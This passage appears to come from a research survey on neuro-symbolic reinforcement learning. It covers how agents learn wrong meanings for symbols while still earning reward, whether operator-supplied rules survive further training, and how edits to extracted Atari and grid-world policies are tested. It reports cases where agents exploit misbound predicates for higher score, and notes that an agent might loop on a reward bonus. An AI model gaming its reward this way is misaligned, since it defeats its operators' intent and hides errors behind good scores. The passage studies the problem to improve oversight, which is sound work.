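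If no wrong mapping of this all-or-nothing kind remains, it has been proved that a network fitting its training outputs perfectly has learned the correct concepts. The proof assumes unlimited data, and that hedging between two lists of concepts with different outputs never gives a more confident answer than committing to one of them.

Researchers have compared these remedies only on classification tasks. Labelling the concepts prevented all shortcuts in digit arithmetic and on two sets of artificial images, but not on BDD-OIA, the set of dashcam images that the pedestrian example comes from. A model trained on BDD-OIA labels each image with the right driving action but never drives. Unlike an agent's actions, its answers don't affect which images it receives next. Marconato and colleagues describe reasoning shortcuts as relatively underexplored in reinforcement learning.

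### Learning symbols from reward

In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) studied an agent that knows its task in symbols but not what the symbols look like. In one of their grid worlds, the agent sees an image and must visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order. It starts with a diagram of the task that shows how each visit brings it closer to the end. Its network learns to recognise the objects by predicting the rewards along the agent's path. A reward only for finishing would give too little information, so the researchers also rewarded progress.

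Since the order doesn't matter, the three objects can have their names assigned in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways without changing any reward. A gem and an empty square play no part in the task, so each can have either name, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. Therefore 6 × 4 = 24 assignments of names fit every possible path, and 23 of them are wrong.

For their simpler set of tasks, Umili and colleagues found that an average of 27.3 out of 3,125 assignments fit, including the correct one. The average was 6 for tasks that also included things to avoid, because a network can't swap an object to avoid with one to visit. The agents still earned almost as much reward as agents given the correct symbols from the start, especially when they saw coordinates instead of images. High reward is therefore poor evidence that the names are right. Marconato and colleagues add that such swaps are harmless within a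 single task but can cause problems when the agent uses its symbols in another. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) extends the approach to agents that also have to learn the structure of the task.

### Learning "left of" in Atari games

Rößler tested whether agents could learn spatial predicates in Kangaroo and Seaquest while people supplied the rules. He replaced each hand-written function in BlendRL with a small network. Each network takes the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects, divided by the screen's width and height, and outputs a truth value. At first he removed the enemies, switched off BlendRL's neural policy and rewarded the agent only for reaching the main goal, such as the joey in Kangaroo.

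With no other guidance, all three Kangaroo agents learned wrong meanings for symbols. One learned meaning of "on the ladder", for example, was closer to "on the ladder two floors above". All three agents still reached the joey from the top floor, and one also reached it from the middle floor. They climbed the top ladder at the right moment, but the truth value that triggered the climb was for a different ladder.

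This happens because the rule for climbing applies if the player is on any ladder. Suppose the player is on the top ladder, and the untrained network gives that ladder a truth value of 0.4 and the other two 0.3 and 0.5. If climbing leads to reward, training mostly raises the 0.5, which belongs to the wrong ladder. The ladders never move, so the wrong ladder is at the same distance whenever the player is on the top one, and the rule still applies when it should. It fails on a lower floor, where no ladder is at that distance.

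In Seaquest, the agents learned mostly sensible meanings without guidance. Rößler hypothesizes that the moving submarine and the changing number of divers provide the variety that Kangaroo lacks. When only one diver is on the screen, for example, the agent can't attribute a reward to the wrong diver.

To correct the Kangaroo agents, Rößler asked Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-4o to write a general definition of each predicate. During training, the program compared the learned predicate with this definition at 2,401 combinations of distances and added a penalty for disagreement:

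total loss = loss from reward + c (1 − γt/T) × disagreement

Here c sets the strength of the penalty and t/T is the fraction of training completed. The penalty fades to zero by the end of training when γ is 1 and stays constant when γ is 0. With a constant penalty, some predicates were still attached to the wrong ladders when c was 0.1 or less, and the agent copied the language model's definitions too closely when c was 1. Agents that used those definitions unchanged scored 984 or less in Kangaroo, so the definitions were a poor substitute for learning.

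Without enemies, the guided agents did almost as well as agents using BlendRL's hand-written predicates. Rößler then held the movement predicates fixed, put the enemies back and trained the neural policy together with new predicates that determine when the agent uses it.

| Kangaroo agent | Score without enemies | Joeys reached | Score with enemies | Joeys reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written predicates (BlendRL) | 3,724 | 2.00 | 5,925 | 3.48 |
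| Learned with GPT-4o's definitions | 3,540 | 2.00 | 4,993 | 0.66 |
| Learned with Claude's definitions | 3,626 | 2.00 | 8,155 | 0.79 |

With enemies present, the agent guided by Claude had the highest average score, though its score varied widely between runs, and it reached far fewer joeys than BlendRL. It had learned to wait at the right-hand edge and punch monkeys as they climbed down. Its predicate "close by a monkey" was true even when the monkey was a floor above, which kept the neural policy in control. In the pedestrian example, right and wrong meanings earn the same reward, but here the wrong meaning helped the agent earn more. Penalising disagreement with a general definition wasn't enough to prevent this.

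A learned predicate can also include a preference. In Seaquest without enemies, the agent guided by Claude scored 981, while the agent with hand-written predicates scored 863. The Claude-guided agent generally gave "left of a diver" lower truth values than "right of a diver", so it tended to go left when it was between two divers. This saved time because the agent didn't hesitate. But an operator would be mistaken to read the lower value as doubt about the submarine's position. Rößler concedes that the agent may have acquired this preference by accident from Claude's definition.

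GRAIL also applies this method to Skiing. There, the learned "left of" and "right of" are true in areas that extend diagonally above each flag, because the skier has to start turning before reaching it. In Kangaroo, the areas follow the floors. These meanings suit the games, but the Skiing predicate is closer to "should start steering right" than to the ordinary meaning of "left of". An operator who reused it in a rule about the skier's current position could get the wrong result.

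Rößler and Shindo et al. both judge the predicates' meanings by looking at heatmaps of where each predicate is true, and they compare agents by score and goals reached. Neither measures how often a predicate is correct. Their Kangaroo results are clear evidence that an agent can earn reward even when its predicates don't have their intended meanings, but they don't show how common such errors are.

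### What an operator would have to inspect

To verify the predicate "pedestrian", an operator needs scenes whose content is known independently of the agent. These must include pedestrians without red lights and red lights without pedestrians, because a network that has swapped the two symbols still gives correct values when both or neither is present. The operator then compares the predicate's value with what each scene contains, and can ignore the agent's action. For real road scenes, people would have to label the images.

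A random sample can easily miss rare errors. If a predicate is wrong in 1% of scenes, the chance that 100 random scenes contain no error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A better test uses scenes that separate concepts the rules treat alike and includes situations that an edited rule would bring about.

For a relation such as "on a ladder", the operator also has to see which objects made it true. A display showing only that "on a ladder" is true would look right when Rößler's misaligned agents climbed the top ladder. A heatmap around a single ladder would reveal the problem, but this is practical only while the predicate depends on two distances. If the predicate also depended on speed or size, one heatmap would not be enough.

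Some checks don't need labelled scenes. Software called countrss estimates how many shortcuts a set of rules allows before any training, if the network processes each object separately. An operator can also train several networks and compare their concepts. Disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong, but networks that agree may all have learned the same shortcut. Summary scores can also mislead. For example, concept collapse detects when a network merges different concepts, but it gives a perfect score to the network that swapped pedestrians and red lights.

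## Experiments with rules supplied or changed during training

An operator who corrects a rule while an agent is still learning can't be sure the correction will last, even if every predicate means what its name suggests. Few experiments directly measure whether such corrections last, because most researchers who put rules into a learning agent did so to make it learn faster.

### Advice-taking agents

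Maclin and Shavlik built a Q-learning agent that accepts advice at any point in its training (*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, 1996). A person watches the agent play and writes suggestions in a simple programming language. In one example, the advice is to move east and then north if an enemy is close by to the west and an obstacle is close by to the north. They had tested an earlier version of the agent in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (1994).

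Software turns the advice into new hidden units in the network that estimates the Q-values. These units connect the sensors that detect the situation to the actions the advice recommends. Advice with two steps also needs a unit that records that the agent has just taken the first step. Q-learning then continues and adjusts the new weights together with the old ones.

The test game took place on a 7 × 7 grid, where the agent had to collect rewards and deal with obstacles and enemies. A game ended when an enemy caught the agent or after 500 steps. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, received one of four pieces of advice and trained for 2,000 more. The comparison agents trained for 3,000 games without advice. Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, summarises the results of the 1994 experiment:

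| Advice | Average total reward | Enemies eliminated | Rewards collected | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| What to do when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

Every piece of advice raised the total reward, by between 30% and 52%. Advice about eliminating enemies led to the most eliminations, and advice about being surrounded led to the longest survival. These results are better evidence than the total reward that the agents used what the advice said. The agents ended at about the same level whether the advice came at the start, after 1,000 games or after 2,000. A later piece of advice can bring further gains, according to the 1996 paper.

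Gustafson (2000), in *Paper Review #5*, doubts that advice reduces the training an agent needs, because the new units need training too. The experiment doesn't settle this, since it compares rewards after equal training rather than the training needed to reach a given reward.

Maclin and Shavlik relied on reward to gradually undo bad advice, so an operator's mistaken suggestion does no lasting harm if the agent's experience contradicts it. But training can also undo a good suggestion that lowers reward, such as one that keeps the agent out of a forbidden room. The operator would not see this happen, because the typed advice stays the same while the weights that once represented it change.

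### Five ways to put a rule into a learning agent

Later systems insert rules at other points in the agent, and the choice largely determines how durable and how visible they are.

| Where the rule enters | Can later learning overrule it? | Can the operator still see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Yes | Only at the start, unless someone extracts the rules again |
| Filter on permitted actions | No, as long as the filter is in place | Yes, but not what the agent would do without it |
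| Bias on exploration or on action values | Yes | Yes, but not how much influence it still has |
| Extra reward | Yes, if the task's own reward outweighs it | The bonus is visible, but its effect on the policy isn't |
| Change to live rule weights | Yes, unless the new weights are so large that learning almost stops | Yes, if the display keeps up with the weights |

### Starting weights

Silva and Gombolay (2021), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, introduced ProLoNets, which are decision trees with adjustable tests. A person writes a tree of if-then rules, and software converts each test into a smooth function:

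σ( α(w·x − c) )

Here x is the list of observations, w gives each observation a weight, c is a cut-off, α sets how sharp the test is, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. In a pole-balancing game, "if the cart is right of centre" becomes a weight of 1 on the cart's position, 0 on everything else, and a cut-off of 0. The leaves of the tree hold preferences for the actions. Policy-gradient training then adjusts all these numbers.

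Untrained people could supply useful rules in this way. Their rules raised the expected reward by more than 80% over the baselines before any training, and by more than 60% after it. The rules themselves may not have lasted, because training can give every observation some weight in every test. For example, "right of centre" might become a test on a mixture of position, speed and angle. An operator would have to read the tree again after training to see whether the rules had changed.

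### Filters and overrides

A filter acts on the learned policy's output without changing the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with External Knowledge by using Logical Neural Networks*, Kimura, Chaudhury and colleagues (2021) used a logical network to block some actions and steer the agent towards others. The network's knowledge came from outside the agent, whereas the text-game agent's logical network learned its rules from reward. Agents with these constraints learned faster than a comparable agent without them.

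*The Actor-Advisor* (2019) gives a formula that covers both strict filters and gentler advice. It multiplies each action's learned probability by the probability that an adviser gives it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π(a) = π_learned(a) · π_advice(a) / Σ π_learned(b) · π_advice(b)

Suppose the learned probabilities for north, east and south are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the adviser gives them 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The agent multiplies each pair and rescales the results to sum to 1, so it goes east with a probability of 0.67 and south with 0.33. It never goes north, whatever it learns, because the adviser's 0 makes that product 0. If the adviser instead gives north 0.1 and the others 0.45 each, the agent goes north with a probability of 0.34. Learning can overrule this milder advice. If reward later raises the learned probability of north to 0.98, with 0.01 for each of the others,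 the agent goes north with a probability of 0.92.

A strict filter can also preserve the habit it blocks. When the advice for north is 0, the learned score for north drops out of the formula, so reward does not directly change it. The score may drift because the actions share a network, but nothing systematically lowers it. If an operator later removed the filter, believing that the agent had learned not to go north, the agent might immediately do so again.

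Rafanelli, Costantini and De Gasperis (2023), in *Experimenting an approach to Neuro-Symbolic RL*, used rules that, whenever they applied, replaced the Q-network's choice of action instead of just blocking it. Their simulated robot searched four-room houses for a target. It measured distances along 40 lines of sight and could turn left, turn right or move forward. One rule turned the robot away from nearby obstacles, and another made it face a nearby door and step towards it.

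Over 600 training episodes, the agent with rules found no target in 60% of episodes, compared with 80% for the agent without them. The rules were active throughout, so some of this improvement must come from the rules' actions, and the comparison doesn't show whether the network learned more. Rafanelli and colleagues gave the robot the obstacle rule so that the network wouldn't have to learn to avoid obstacles. This reduces the training needed, but it also makes the rule hard to delete later, because the network has had little chance to learn what happens when the robot drives at a wall.

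### Adding advice to the action values

In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) tested rules that influence a choice without deciding it. They used simulated football, in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents on a 20 × 20 metre pitch. The player with the ball can hold it or pass, and the team earns reward for every moment it keeps possession. When a rule applies, the program adds 2.0 to the value of an action the rule recommends, or subtracts 2.0 from the value of one it advises against.

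One of their rules advised players to hold the ball if no opponent was within 8 metres. The researchers wrote it after noticing that players passed too often early in training. In five runs with the rule and five without, players given the rule consistently kept the ball longer but, surprisingly, didn't learn any faster. A rule about passing to a teammate in an empty quarter of the pitch didn't speed up learning either.

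Kuhlmann and colleagues point out that the agent can unlearn advice by adjusting its own estimates. Suppose a rule adds 2.0 to the value of holding the ball, when holding is really worth 8 and passing is worth 9. Both learned estimates start at 0, so the total of estimate and advice is 2 for holding and 0 for passing, and the player holds. Training compares these totals with what happens, so the estimate for holding settles at 6 and the one for passing at 9. The totals are now 8 and 9, and the player passes. The rule is still in the file and still adds 2.0, but it no longer affects the choice.

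An operator who read only the rules would think this one was in force. The operator could check by briefly switching it off to see whether the preferred action changes, but even this could mislead. Without the rule, the sums would be 6 for holding and 9 for passing, so the player would still pass. If holding were worth 10 instead, its estimate would settle at 8, and removing the rule would make the player pass when it should hold. Deleting advice that the agent had fully absorbed could therefore worsen its choices, at least until the estimates adjusted again.

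The same researchers were working on advice in plain English, which would suit operators who can't program. Their software learned from 500 examples to translate English sentences into the formal language. It translated about a third of new sentences completely correctly, and most of its other translations were mostly correct. A mostly correct translation may still produce a wrong rule, so the operator would need to check the formal version.

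*A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (2020) describes a method in which people write rules while an agent runs, and the agent keeps them and applies them to many states. This needs much less human guidance than advice about single states, which would require constant supervision, but a mistake in a rule also affects many states.

### Guiding a Q-network with a logic program

*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests the effect of incomplete rules. Its system, SR-DQN, uses a fixed logic program at every step. The program's rules came from earlier work on easier versions of the same games.

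When the agent explores, it chooses actions at random, with weights that depend on the program's suggestions instead of equal weights. Each suggested action has weight ρ, the confidence in the rules, and every other action has weight 1 − ρ. The researchers set ρ to 0.8. In DoorKey, the grid game with locked doors and coloured keys, the agent has five actions. If the program suggests one of them, its weight is 0.8 and the other four have 0.2 each, so the agent picks the suggested action half the time and each of the others one time in eight.

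When the agent isn't exploring, it multiplies each Q-value by 1 + εw and chooses the action with the highest result. ε is the current probability of exploring, and w is the action's weight after rescaling, which is 0.5 or 0.125 in this example. Training starts with ε at 1 and lowers it gradually, which also weakens the rules' influence.

In DoorKey, ε never falls below 0.3, so the rules keep some influence throughout training. Suppose the network assigns a value of 0.60 to moving forward and 0.55 to picking up the key, and the program suggests picking up the key. The adjusted values are 0.60 × 1.0375 = 0.6225 and 0.55 × 1.15 = 0.6325, so the agent picks up the key. The program can still reverse a decision this way, but only when the network's values are close.

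If both Q-values were negative, multiplying by the larger factor would make the suggested action look worse. This flaw doesn't show up in the test games because neither gives negative rewards, but in a game with penalties, the rules could make the agent less likely to take the actions they suggest.

### Results with partial rules

The rules for DoorKey came from a 5 × 5 grid with one key. The researchers used them on 8 × 8 grids with one, two or four keys and on 16 × 16 grids with one or two keys. On the 8 × 8 grid, SR-DQN did about as well as an ordinary deep Q-network with one key, but its average return was more than twice as high with two or four. On the 16 × 16 grids, it was the only method with an acceptable return. The researchers left out the 16 × 16 grid with four keys because every method did poorly there.

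The second game, OfficeWorld, is a better test of incomplete rules. In one task, the agent had to bring coffee and mail to an office, but its rules covered only the coffee. In another, it had to visit rooms A, B and C, but its rules mentioned only A and B. SR-DQN still had the highest average return by the end of training in both tasks, over five random seeds. Consulting the program added no more than 5% to the training time.

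These rules are incomplete but mostly sensible. The researchers didn't test rules that recommend the wrong action, such as picking up a key of the wrong colour. They did vary ρ, and performance was worse when ρ was close to 1 and when it was 0.5 or less. They attribute the poor results at low values to the rules having too little influence. This is right for 0.5, where the rules have no effect because all actions have the same weight. Below 0.5, however, a suggested action has a lower weight than the others, so the agent tends to avoid it. An operator who set ρ to 0.2 to express mild trust would steer the agent away from the actions the rules recommend.

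Using the rules only to adjust Q-values worked almost as well as using them for both Q-values and exploration. Using them only for exploration helped less, though returns rose faster at the very beginning. Performance also fell significantly when ε dropped faster and further. Perhaps the network needed more exploration, or some of the return came from rules that were still correcting its choices. Testing the trained network with the rules switched off would distinguish these explanations.

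The program doesn't change during training, so the operator can read it at any time. The operator could also easily edit it halfway through, because the agent uses it at every step, but the edit might have little effect. In OfficeWorld, ε drops to 0.05 within the first tenth of training. If the program then suggests one of the four actions, that action's Q-value gains only about 2% relative to the others. An operator who noticed a problem later would have to raise ε as well as change the rule, and a higher ε would also make the agent act at random more often.

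### Extra reward

The main method compared with SR-DQN in these tests used a reward machine, a diagram of the task's stages, to give the agent a bonus for moving from one stage to the next. In OfficeWorld, this method learned more slowly than SR-DQN and reached a lower average return, with more variation between runs. The researchers chose the bonus sizes on easier versions of the games, so other sizes might have worked better on the harder ones.

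A bonus affects the agent only through learning, so if an operator adds one halfway through training, the agent's behavior won't change until it has received the bonus often enough to alter its estimates. The agent may also exploit the bonus. If a rule gave 0.1 for picking up a key and the agent could put the key down again, it might pick it up and put it down over and over.

There is a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state a score Φ and pays

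γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′. With γ at 0.99 and a score of 1 for holding the key, picking it up pays 0.99 and putting it down costs 1, so repeating the two earns nothing. Bonuses of this form don't change which policy is best. This protects the agent from a badly chosen bonus, but it also means that an operator can't use one to forbid something that the task rewards.

### Rules that the agent writes itself

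In the experiments so far, people chose the rules or took them from earlier work. *Deduction with Induction*, by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, presents HRL-ID, a 2025 system whose agent instead finds rules during training and immediately uses them to choose its next goals. The agent's upper level picks a goal, such as a ladder or a key, and a neural network at the lower level moves the player there.

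HRL-ID looks for chains of relations. It represents each relation as a table with a 1 wherever the relation holds between two objects. Multiplying two tables finds pairs of objects connected through a third. For example, if one path leads from the kangaroo to the low ladder and another from the low ladder to the low apple, the product links the kangaroo to the apple. An attention mechanism learns which relations and chain lengths matter, and the system turns the strongest into rules.

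At each decision, the program follows the first rule whose conditions hold. The learned upper-level policy and random exploration are used only when no rule applies. The system also tracks how often the agent reaches each goal. If this success rate changes by more than a set amount, the system replaces all its rules with a new set extracted from the recorded states.

Rules supplied at the start of training take effect at once because rules have priority over the network. But they disappear the first time the system replaces its rule set, unless it finds them again. A rule that an operator edited partway through training would disappear in the same way.

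The trigger for replacement is also a poor measure of whether a rule is good. It responds to a change in success rate in either direction, so the system can discard the rules that helped raise a goal's success rate from 40% to 70%. If the success rate stays at 10%, the system replaces nothing.

Zhang and colleagues tested HRL-ID on parts of three Atari games and report the results mostly as learning curves. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to fetch a key, all methods earned almost nothing for the first 200,000 steps. HRL-ID then improved faster than the other hierarchical and rule-learning systems, while ordinary deep Q-learning barely improved. In Kangaroo, the ordinary methods were ahead at first, probably because HRL-ID focused on collecting items and ignored enemies it could have attacked for points. In Adventure, HRL-ID was ahead mainly early in training.

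The researchers also moved rules between games by replacing "key" with the general idea of something to collect, and then with "apple" in Kangaroo. The transferred rules made no visible difference at first but helped later in training.

The printed rules show how much an operator would need to know before changing one. These are two of the rules for the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, in plainer notation:

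- go to the key if the agent doesn't have it
- go to the skull if the agent is on the right-hand ladder and there is a path from there to the skull

The second rule may simply use the skull as a landmark, since the skull lies on the route between two ladders. But an operator might well delete the rule because the skull kills the player on contact. If the program checks the rules in the order printed, the second can apply only after the agent has the key, because the first always applies until then. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any edits by people.

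*Neuro-Symbolic Decision Making for Autonomous Agents* (Veronese, 2026) describes a method in which a program called FastLAS regularly derives rules from batches of the agent's recent experience. The rules make some actions more likely during exploration but exclude none, so the agent can still discover that a rule is wrong, and the learning algorithm keeps its guarantee of eventually finding the best policy. The method converged faster than learning without rules, but it works only for agents that store their values in a table.

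These rules describe what the agent currently tends to do, so an operator's edits would change the description, and the next batch of experience would overwrite them. The description may also be inaccurate. Veronese notes that researchers lack good ways to measure how closely such rules match a neural policy, and plans to develop measures of agreement, coverage and consistency.

### Hard and soft edits: an illustration

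If the rules themselves produce the actions, an operator can change the rules' weights directly. How long the change lasts depends partly on the size of the new weights. The following calculation, which isn't an experimental result, illustrates this with the AND node from *Neural DNF-MT*.

An operator who adds a rule with two conditions can make a hard edit by giving both conditions a weight of 6, or a soft edit by giving both a weight of 1. Both versions are true in the same cases, because the node's total is w(1 − 2k), where w is the weight and k is the number of conditions that fail. They differ in how strongly training corrects their weights, because the node applies tanh to its total and each correction is therefore multiplied by 1 − tanh²(total).

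| Conditions | Total, weights of 6 | Signal let through | Total, weights of 1 | Signal let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 6 | 0.000025 | 1 | 0.42 |
| One true | −6 | 0.000025 | −1 | 0.42 |
| Both false | −18 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | −3 | 0.0099 |

When both conditions are true, the soft edit lets through about 17,000 times more gradient than the hard edit. With a learning rate of 0.01 and everything else in the calculation equal to 1, moving a weight by 0.1 takes about 24 steps if it is soft and about 400,000 if it is hard.

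The hard edit therefore persists, but training on reward can hardly improve it. If the operator chose a slightly wrong condition, the agent will keep it. Training can improve the soft edit, but it can also quickly remove one of the rule's conditions. Once one weight drops below half of the other, the node is true even when the condition with the smaller weight fails.

In real training, a hard weight could move much faster than this calculation suggests, because many agents learn with Adam, which enlarges the updates of weights whose corrections have been small. An operator who needs an edit to stay should freeze its weights rather than rely on their size, though the rest of the network could still learn to work around the edit.

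The same trade-off applies to agents such as NUDGE that divide weight among candidate rules. How easily a rule's share p can change depends on p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a rule with a share of one half. If an operator lowers a rule's weight to −10 while two others are at 0, it is 0.000023, so the suppressed rule would take a long time to regain its share.

### When a person edits what the agent has learned

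The experiments above use rules that people wrote or that the agent induced. None had a person read and edit a rule that the agent had learned from reward and then let the agent continue learning from reward.

*Skill Acquisition Via Transfer Learning and Advice Taking*, by Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues, describes a system that comes close to letting an operator edit learned rules during training. The system learned rules for when to take certain actions in one task and passed them as advice to an agent learning a related task. A person specified how the two tasks corresponded and could add advice. The second agent kept learning and could depart from the rules where they were imperfect. The person thus influenced learned rules before further learning, but the rules went to a new agent with a new task. An operator who corrects an agent partway through training has to deal with everything else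 that agent has already learned.

In other work, people have edited an AI teammate's decision tree between rounds of a game, but this doesn't show whether an edit remains after the teammate learns further from reward.

The researchers behind *Neural DNF-MT* suggest that an edited program could give further training a good start, but they left this to future work.

Before training could resume with the edited rules, someone would have to restore tanh, because the step function that replaces it during the conversion blocks the learning signal. If the edit adapts the agent to a new task, the critic's old estimates would also be wrong and would misdirect the agent's learning until the critic had learned the new task.

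The penalty on OR weights could also interfere with an operator's edits. It pushes weights above 3 towards 6 and smaller ones towards 0, so a connection added with a weight of 1 could shrink even if the rule earned reward, unless someone switched the penalty off.

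## Experiments with rules edited after training

Researchers have shown several times that a small edit to an agent after training can fix a known fault, but they have measured the edits' other effects much less.

### The published edits

Kohler and colleagues extracted Python programs for three Atari games from trained networks, then edited the programs. *Neural DNF-MT* reports edits that adapted a logic program for Door Corridor to two new versions of the task. Delfosse and colleagues had already changed a condition in a NUDGE policy in 2023, for a version of 3Fishes in which colour, not size, determines which fish are safe to eat.

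| Task | Original behavior | Edit | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Fishes with colours | Compares sizes | Replace "is bigger" with "same colour" | Return of 3.26, against −0.37 for an unedited neural agent |
| Seaquest | Doesn't take collected divers to the surface | Add a first line that sends the submarine up | At least one diver saved in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6% |
| Pong | Uses the opponent's height in one of six conditions | Use the ball's height there | Same performance in ordinary Pong and no drop against the lazy opponent |
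| Tennis | One program for the whole court | Two programs, chosen by which player is higher on the screen | Better than a single program of 32 or 64 nodes |
| Door Corridor, goal toggled from in front | Walks into the goal | Stop in front of it and toggle | Finished in 8 steps, the minimum |
| Door Corridor, goal toggled from on top | Walks into the goal | Walk in, then toggle | Finished in 9 steps, the minimum |

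The Pong condition was "if Enemy.y <= 0.25", with one move if it was true and the opposite move otherwise. Kohler and colleagues replaced Enemy.y with Ball.y and kept the 0.25. This worked because the two heights are nearly interchangeable in ordinary Pong, so the same cut-off suits both. The study that first exposed the fault had corrected it by hiding the opponent and retraining a network.

In Door Corridor, the "toggle" action opens doors, and the new versions also require it at the goal. A neural agent trained on the original task couldn't finish either new version within the step limit. For the first version, the edited program goes forward if a_2 is true and a_1 is false, and a new rule makes it toggle if a_1 and a_12 are true and a_3 is false. The network invented these predicates, so their names don't indicate what they mean. The edit works because a_1 is true in front of the goal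 and false wherever the agent has to keep moving forward. An editor can only discover this by checking what the agent sees in each case.

In the second version, the new rule is to toggle if a_2, a_3 and a_11 are all false. Each of the other rules needs one of these to be true, so the new rule is a default when no other rule applies. This is safe in a corridor with nine situations, but in a larger environment the agent might toggle whenever it met an unforeseen situation.

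The Tennis change is closer to a redesign than an edit, since Kohler and colleagues had to extract two new programs, one for each side of the net. A person who knew the game supplied this split. The tree-fitting software could have made it, because the difference between the players' heights was among the available tests. But the software chooses tests one at a time by their immediate benefit, so it may have missed a split that helps only once further tests are added.

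### What the editors already knew

These experiments show that small, effective edits exist, but they provide little evidence about whether an operator would find them. The editors had built the systems, knew the games, and knew beforehand what was wrong. They then measured the behavior they had meant to change. An operator usually starts with less, perhaps only the impression that the agent is doing something odd. The experiments also give no success rate, because the papers describe no edits that failed.

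The comparisons with neural agents are uneven too. In Door Corridor and 3Fishes, the editor built the new requirement into the rules, while the neural agent received no information about it. A fairer comparison would give the neural agent the same instruction, as a rule checked before the network chooses an action. This would be easy in Seaquest, where a program could send the submarine up when a diver is on board and let the network decide otherwise. The program would need the positions of objects, but the rest of the policy wouldn't have to be readable. The Pong edit is better evidence for readable rules, because it corrects a condition inside the policy, and a network has no single line to correct.

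### A rule placed first

The line that Kohler and colleagues added to the Seaquest program reads:

`if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"`

The "return" command ends the program for that step, so whenever a diver is on board, the agent goes up and the program never reaches the conditions below. The old rules for sharks, submarines and missiles are still in the file, but they have no effect on those steps.

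Nearly every action in the original program combines a movement with firing. "UP" does not, so the agent stops shooting as soon as it has a diver, and it rises even if a shark is directly above. It also can't go back down for a second diver while it is carrying the first. Counting the cases with at least one diver saved would reveal none of this, since one rescue and six rescues count the same. A fuller test would measure several side effects:

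| Measure | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Divers saved per game | The agent surfaces too early to collect more |
| Game score | Holding fire costs points |
| Lives lost while the new line is active | The agent rises into enemies |
| Share of steps decided by the new line | Little of the old program still runs |
| Time spent at the surface | The agent gets stuck there |

The condition is also easy to misread. It tests a horizontal position, presumably because an absent diver's position is recorded as 0. The name diver_0 doesn't show whether the diver is on board or still swimming. If diver_0 meant a swimming diver, the rule would send the submarine up before it had collected anyone.

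A milder edit could return "UPFIRE", an action the program already uses. The new rule could also go below the rules that deal with danger. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026) uses this order for a survival game with nine floors. Its program checks survival and combat rules first, and rules for a new task go into a fixed place below them. The Seaquest program has no such place, because its dodging and shooting are spread over all its branches.

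### Finding and running the differences

An edit can matter only in states where the old and new policies choose different actions. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, call these disagreement states and describe a way to collect them. One policy plays while the software computes the action the other would have chosen. When the actions differ, the second policy takes over for a few steps, the software records where it ends up, and the game returns to the point of disagreement. The two policies must then swap roles, because the policy in control determines which states come up. The old Seaquest agent seldom brings a diver to the surface, so a test that followed only that agent would provide little data on what the new one does there.

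Many disagreements are harmless. Two driving agents may overtake a car on different sides and end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore rank disagreements by how far apart the two policies end up, using the value estimates the agents learned in training. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same branching method to compare the states that the policies reach. Rankings based on value can mislead an operator who is correcting a badly specified reward. The original Seaquest network, for example, learned its values from a reward for killing enemies, so a ranking based on its estimates would put lost points above lost divers.

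Gallego's system runs the old and new programs from the same saved state with the same random seed, so that differences between game worlds don't obscure the effect of the edit. Where an edit isn't supposed to apply, the system checks that both programs choose the same actions. It tests the edit by using it once and then returning to the old program, by using it whenever it applies, and by playing complete new games with it. Coding agents (language models that write and test programs) made the edits, and they could read the game's source code.

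The longer tests matter because an edit can improve a local result and still worsen the agent's overall performance. Across the coding agents' edits, the effect on reaching the next floor was negatively correlated with the effect on reaching the last one. Gallego illustrates how this can happen. If an agent completes a subtask 90% of the time but is left so depleted that it then has a 20% chance of finishing the game, its overall chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. If it completes the subtask only 80% of the time but then has a 50% chance of finishing, its overall chance is 40%. "At least one diver saved" is also a local measure.

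Average reward can also be misleading. When the coding agents received only the results of whole games, they raised the average return from 56 to 84, but the program reached the last floor in only 0.29% of games. With feedback on separate stages and tests from saved states, it eventually reached the last floor in 50.49% of games, measured over 2,048 new game worlds.

Software engineers call it differential testing when they run several versions of a program on the same inputs. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) recommends it for finding what an update improved or damaged. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, apply it to reinforcement learning by training a challenger on records of the original agent's behavior. Their system reports a fault if, from the same starting state,

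challenger's reward > original agent's reward + δ

In their experiments δ was 0, so any shortfall counted, and the system reported an average of 2,518 faults per environment. The result depends entirely on the reward. If an operator compared the two Seaquest programs by game score, a rescue that lowered the score would count against the edit. He and colleagues suggest adding any new concern to the reward before running the test again.

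### Accepting or rejecting an edit

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, built a complete accept-or-reject loop. Their edits are deletions that software proposes in order to make a large tree readable, but the same loop could test an operator's correction. They first copy a trained network into a decision tree with up to 1,024 leaves, the end points where the tree names an action. Then the software repeats these steps:

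1. Run the policy and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its reward.
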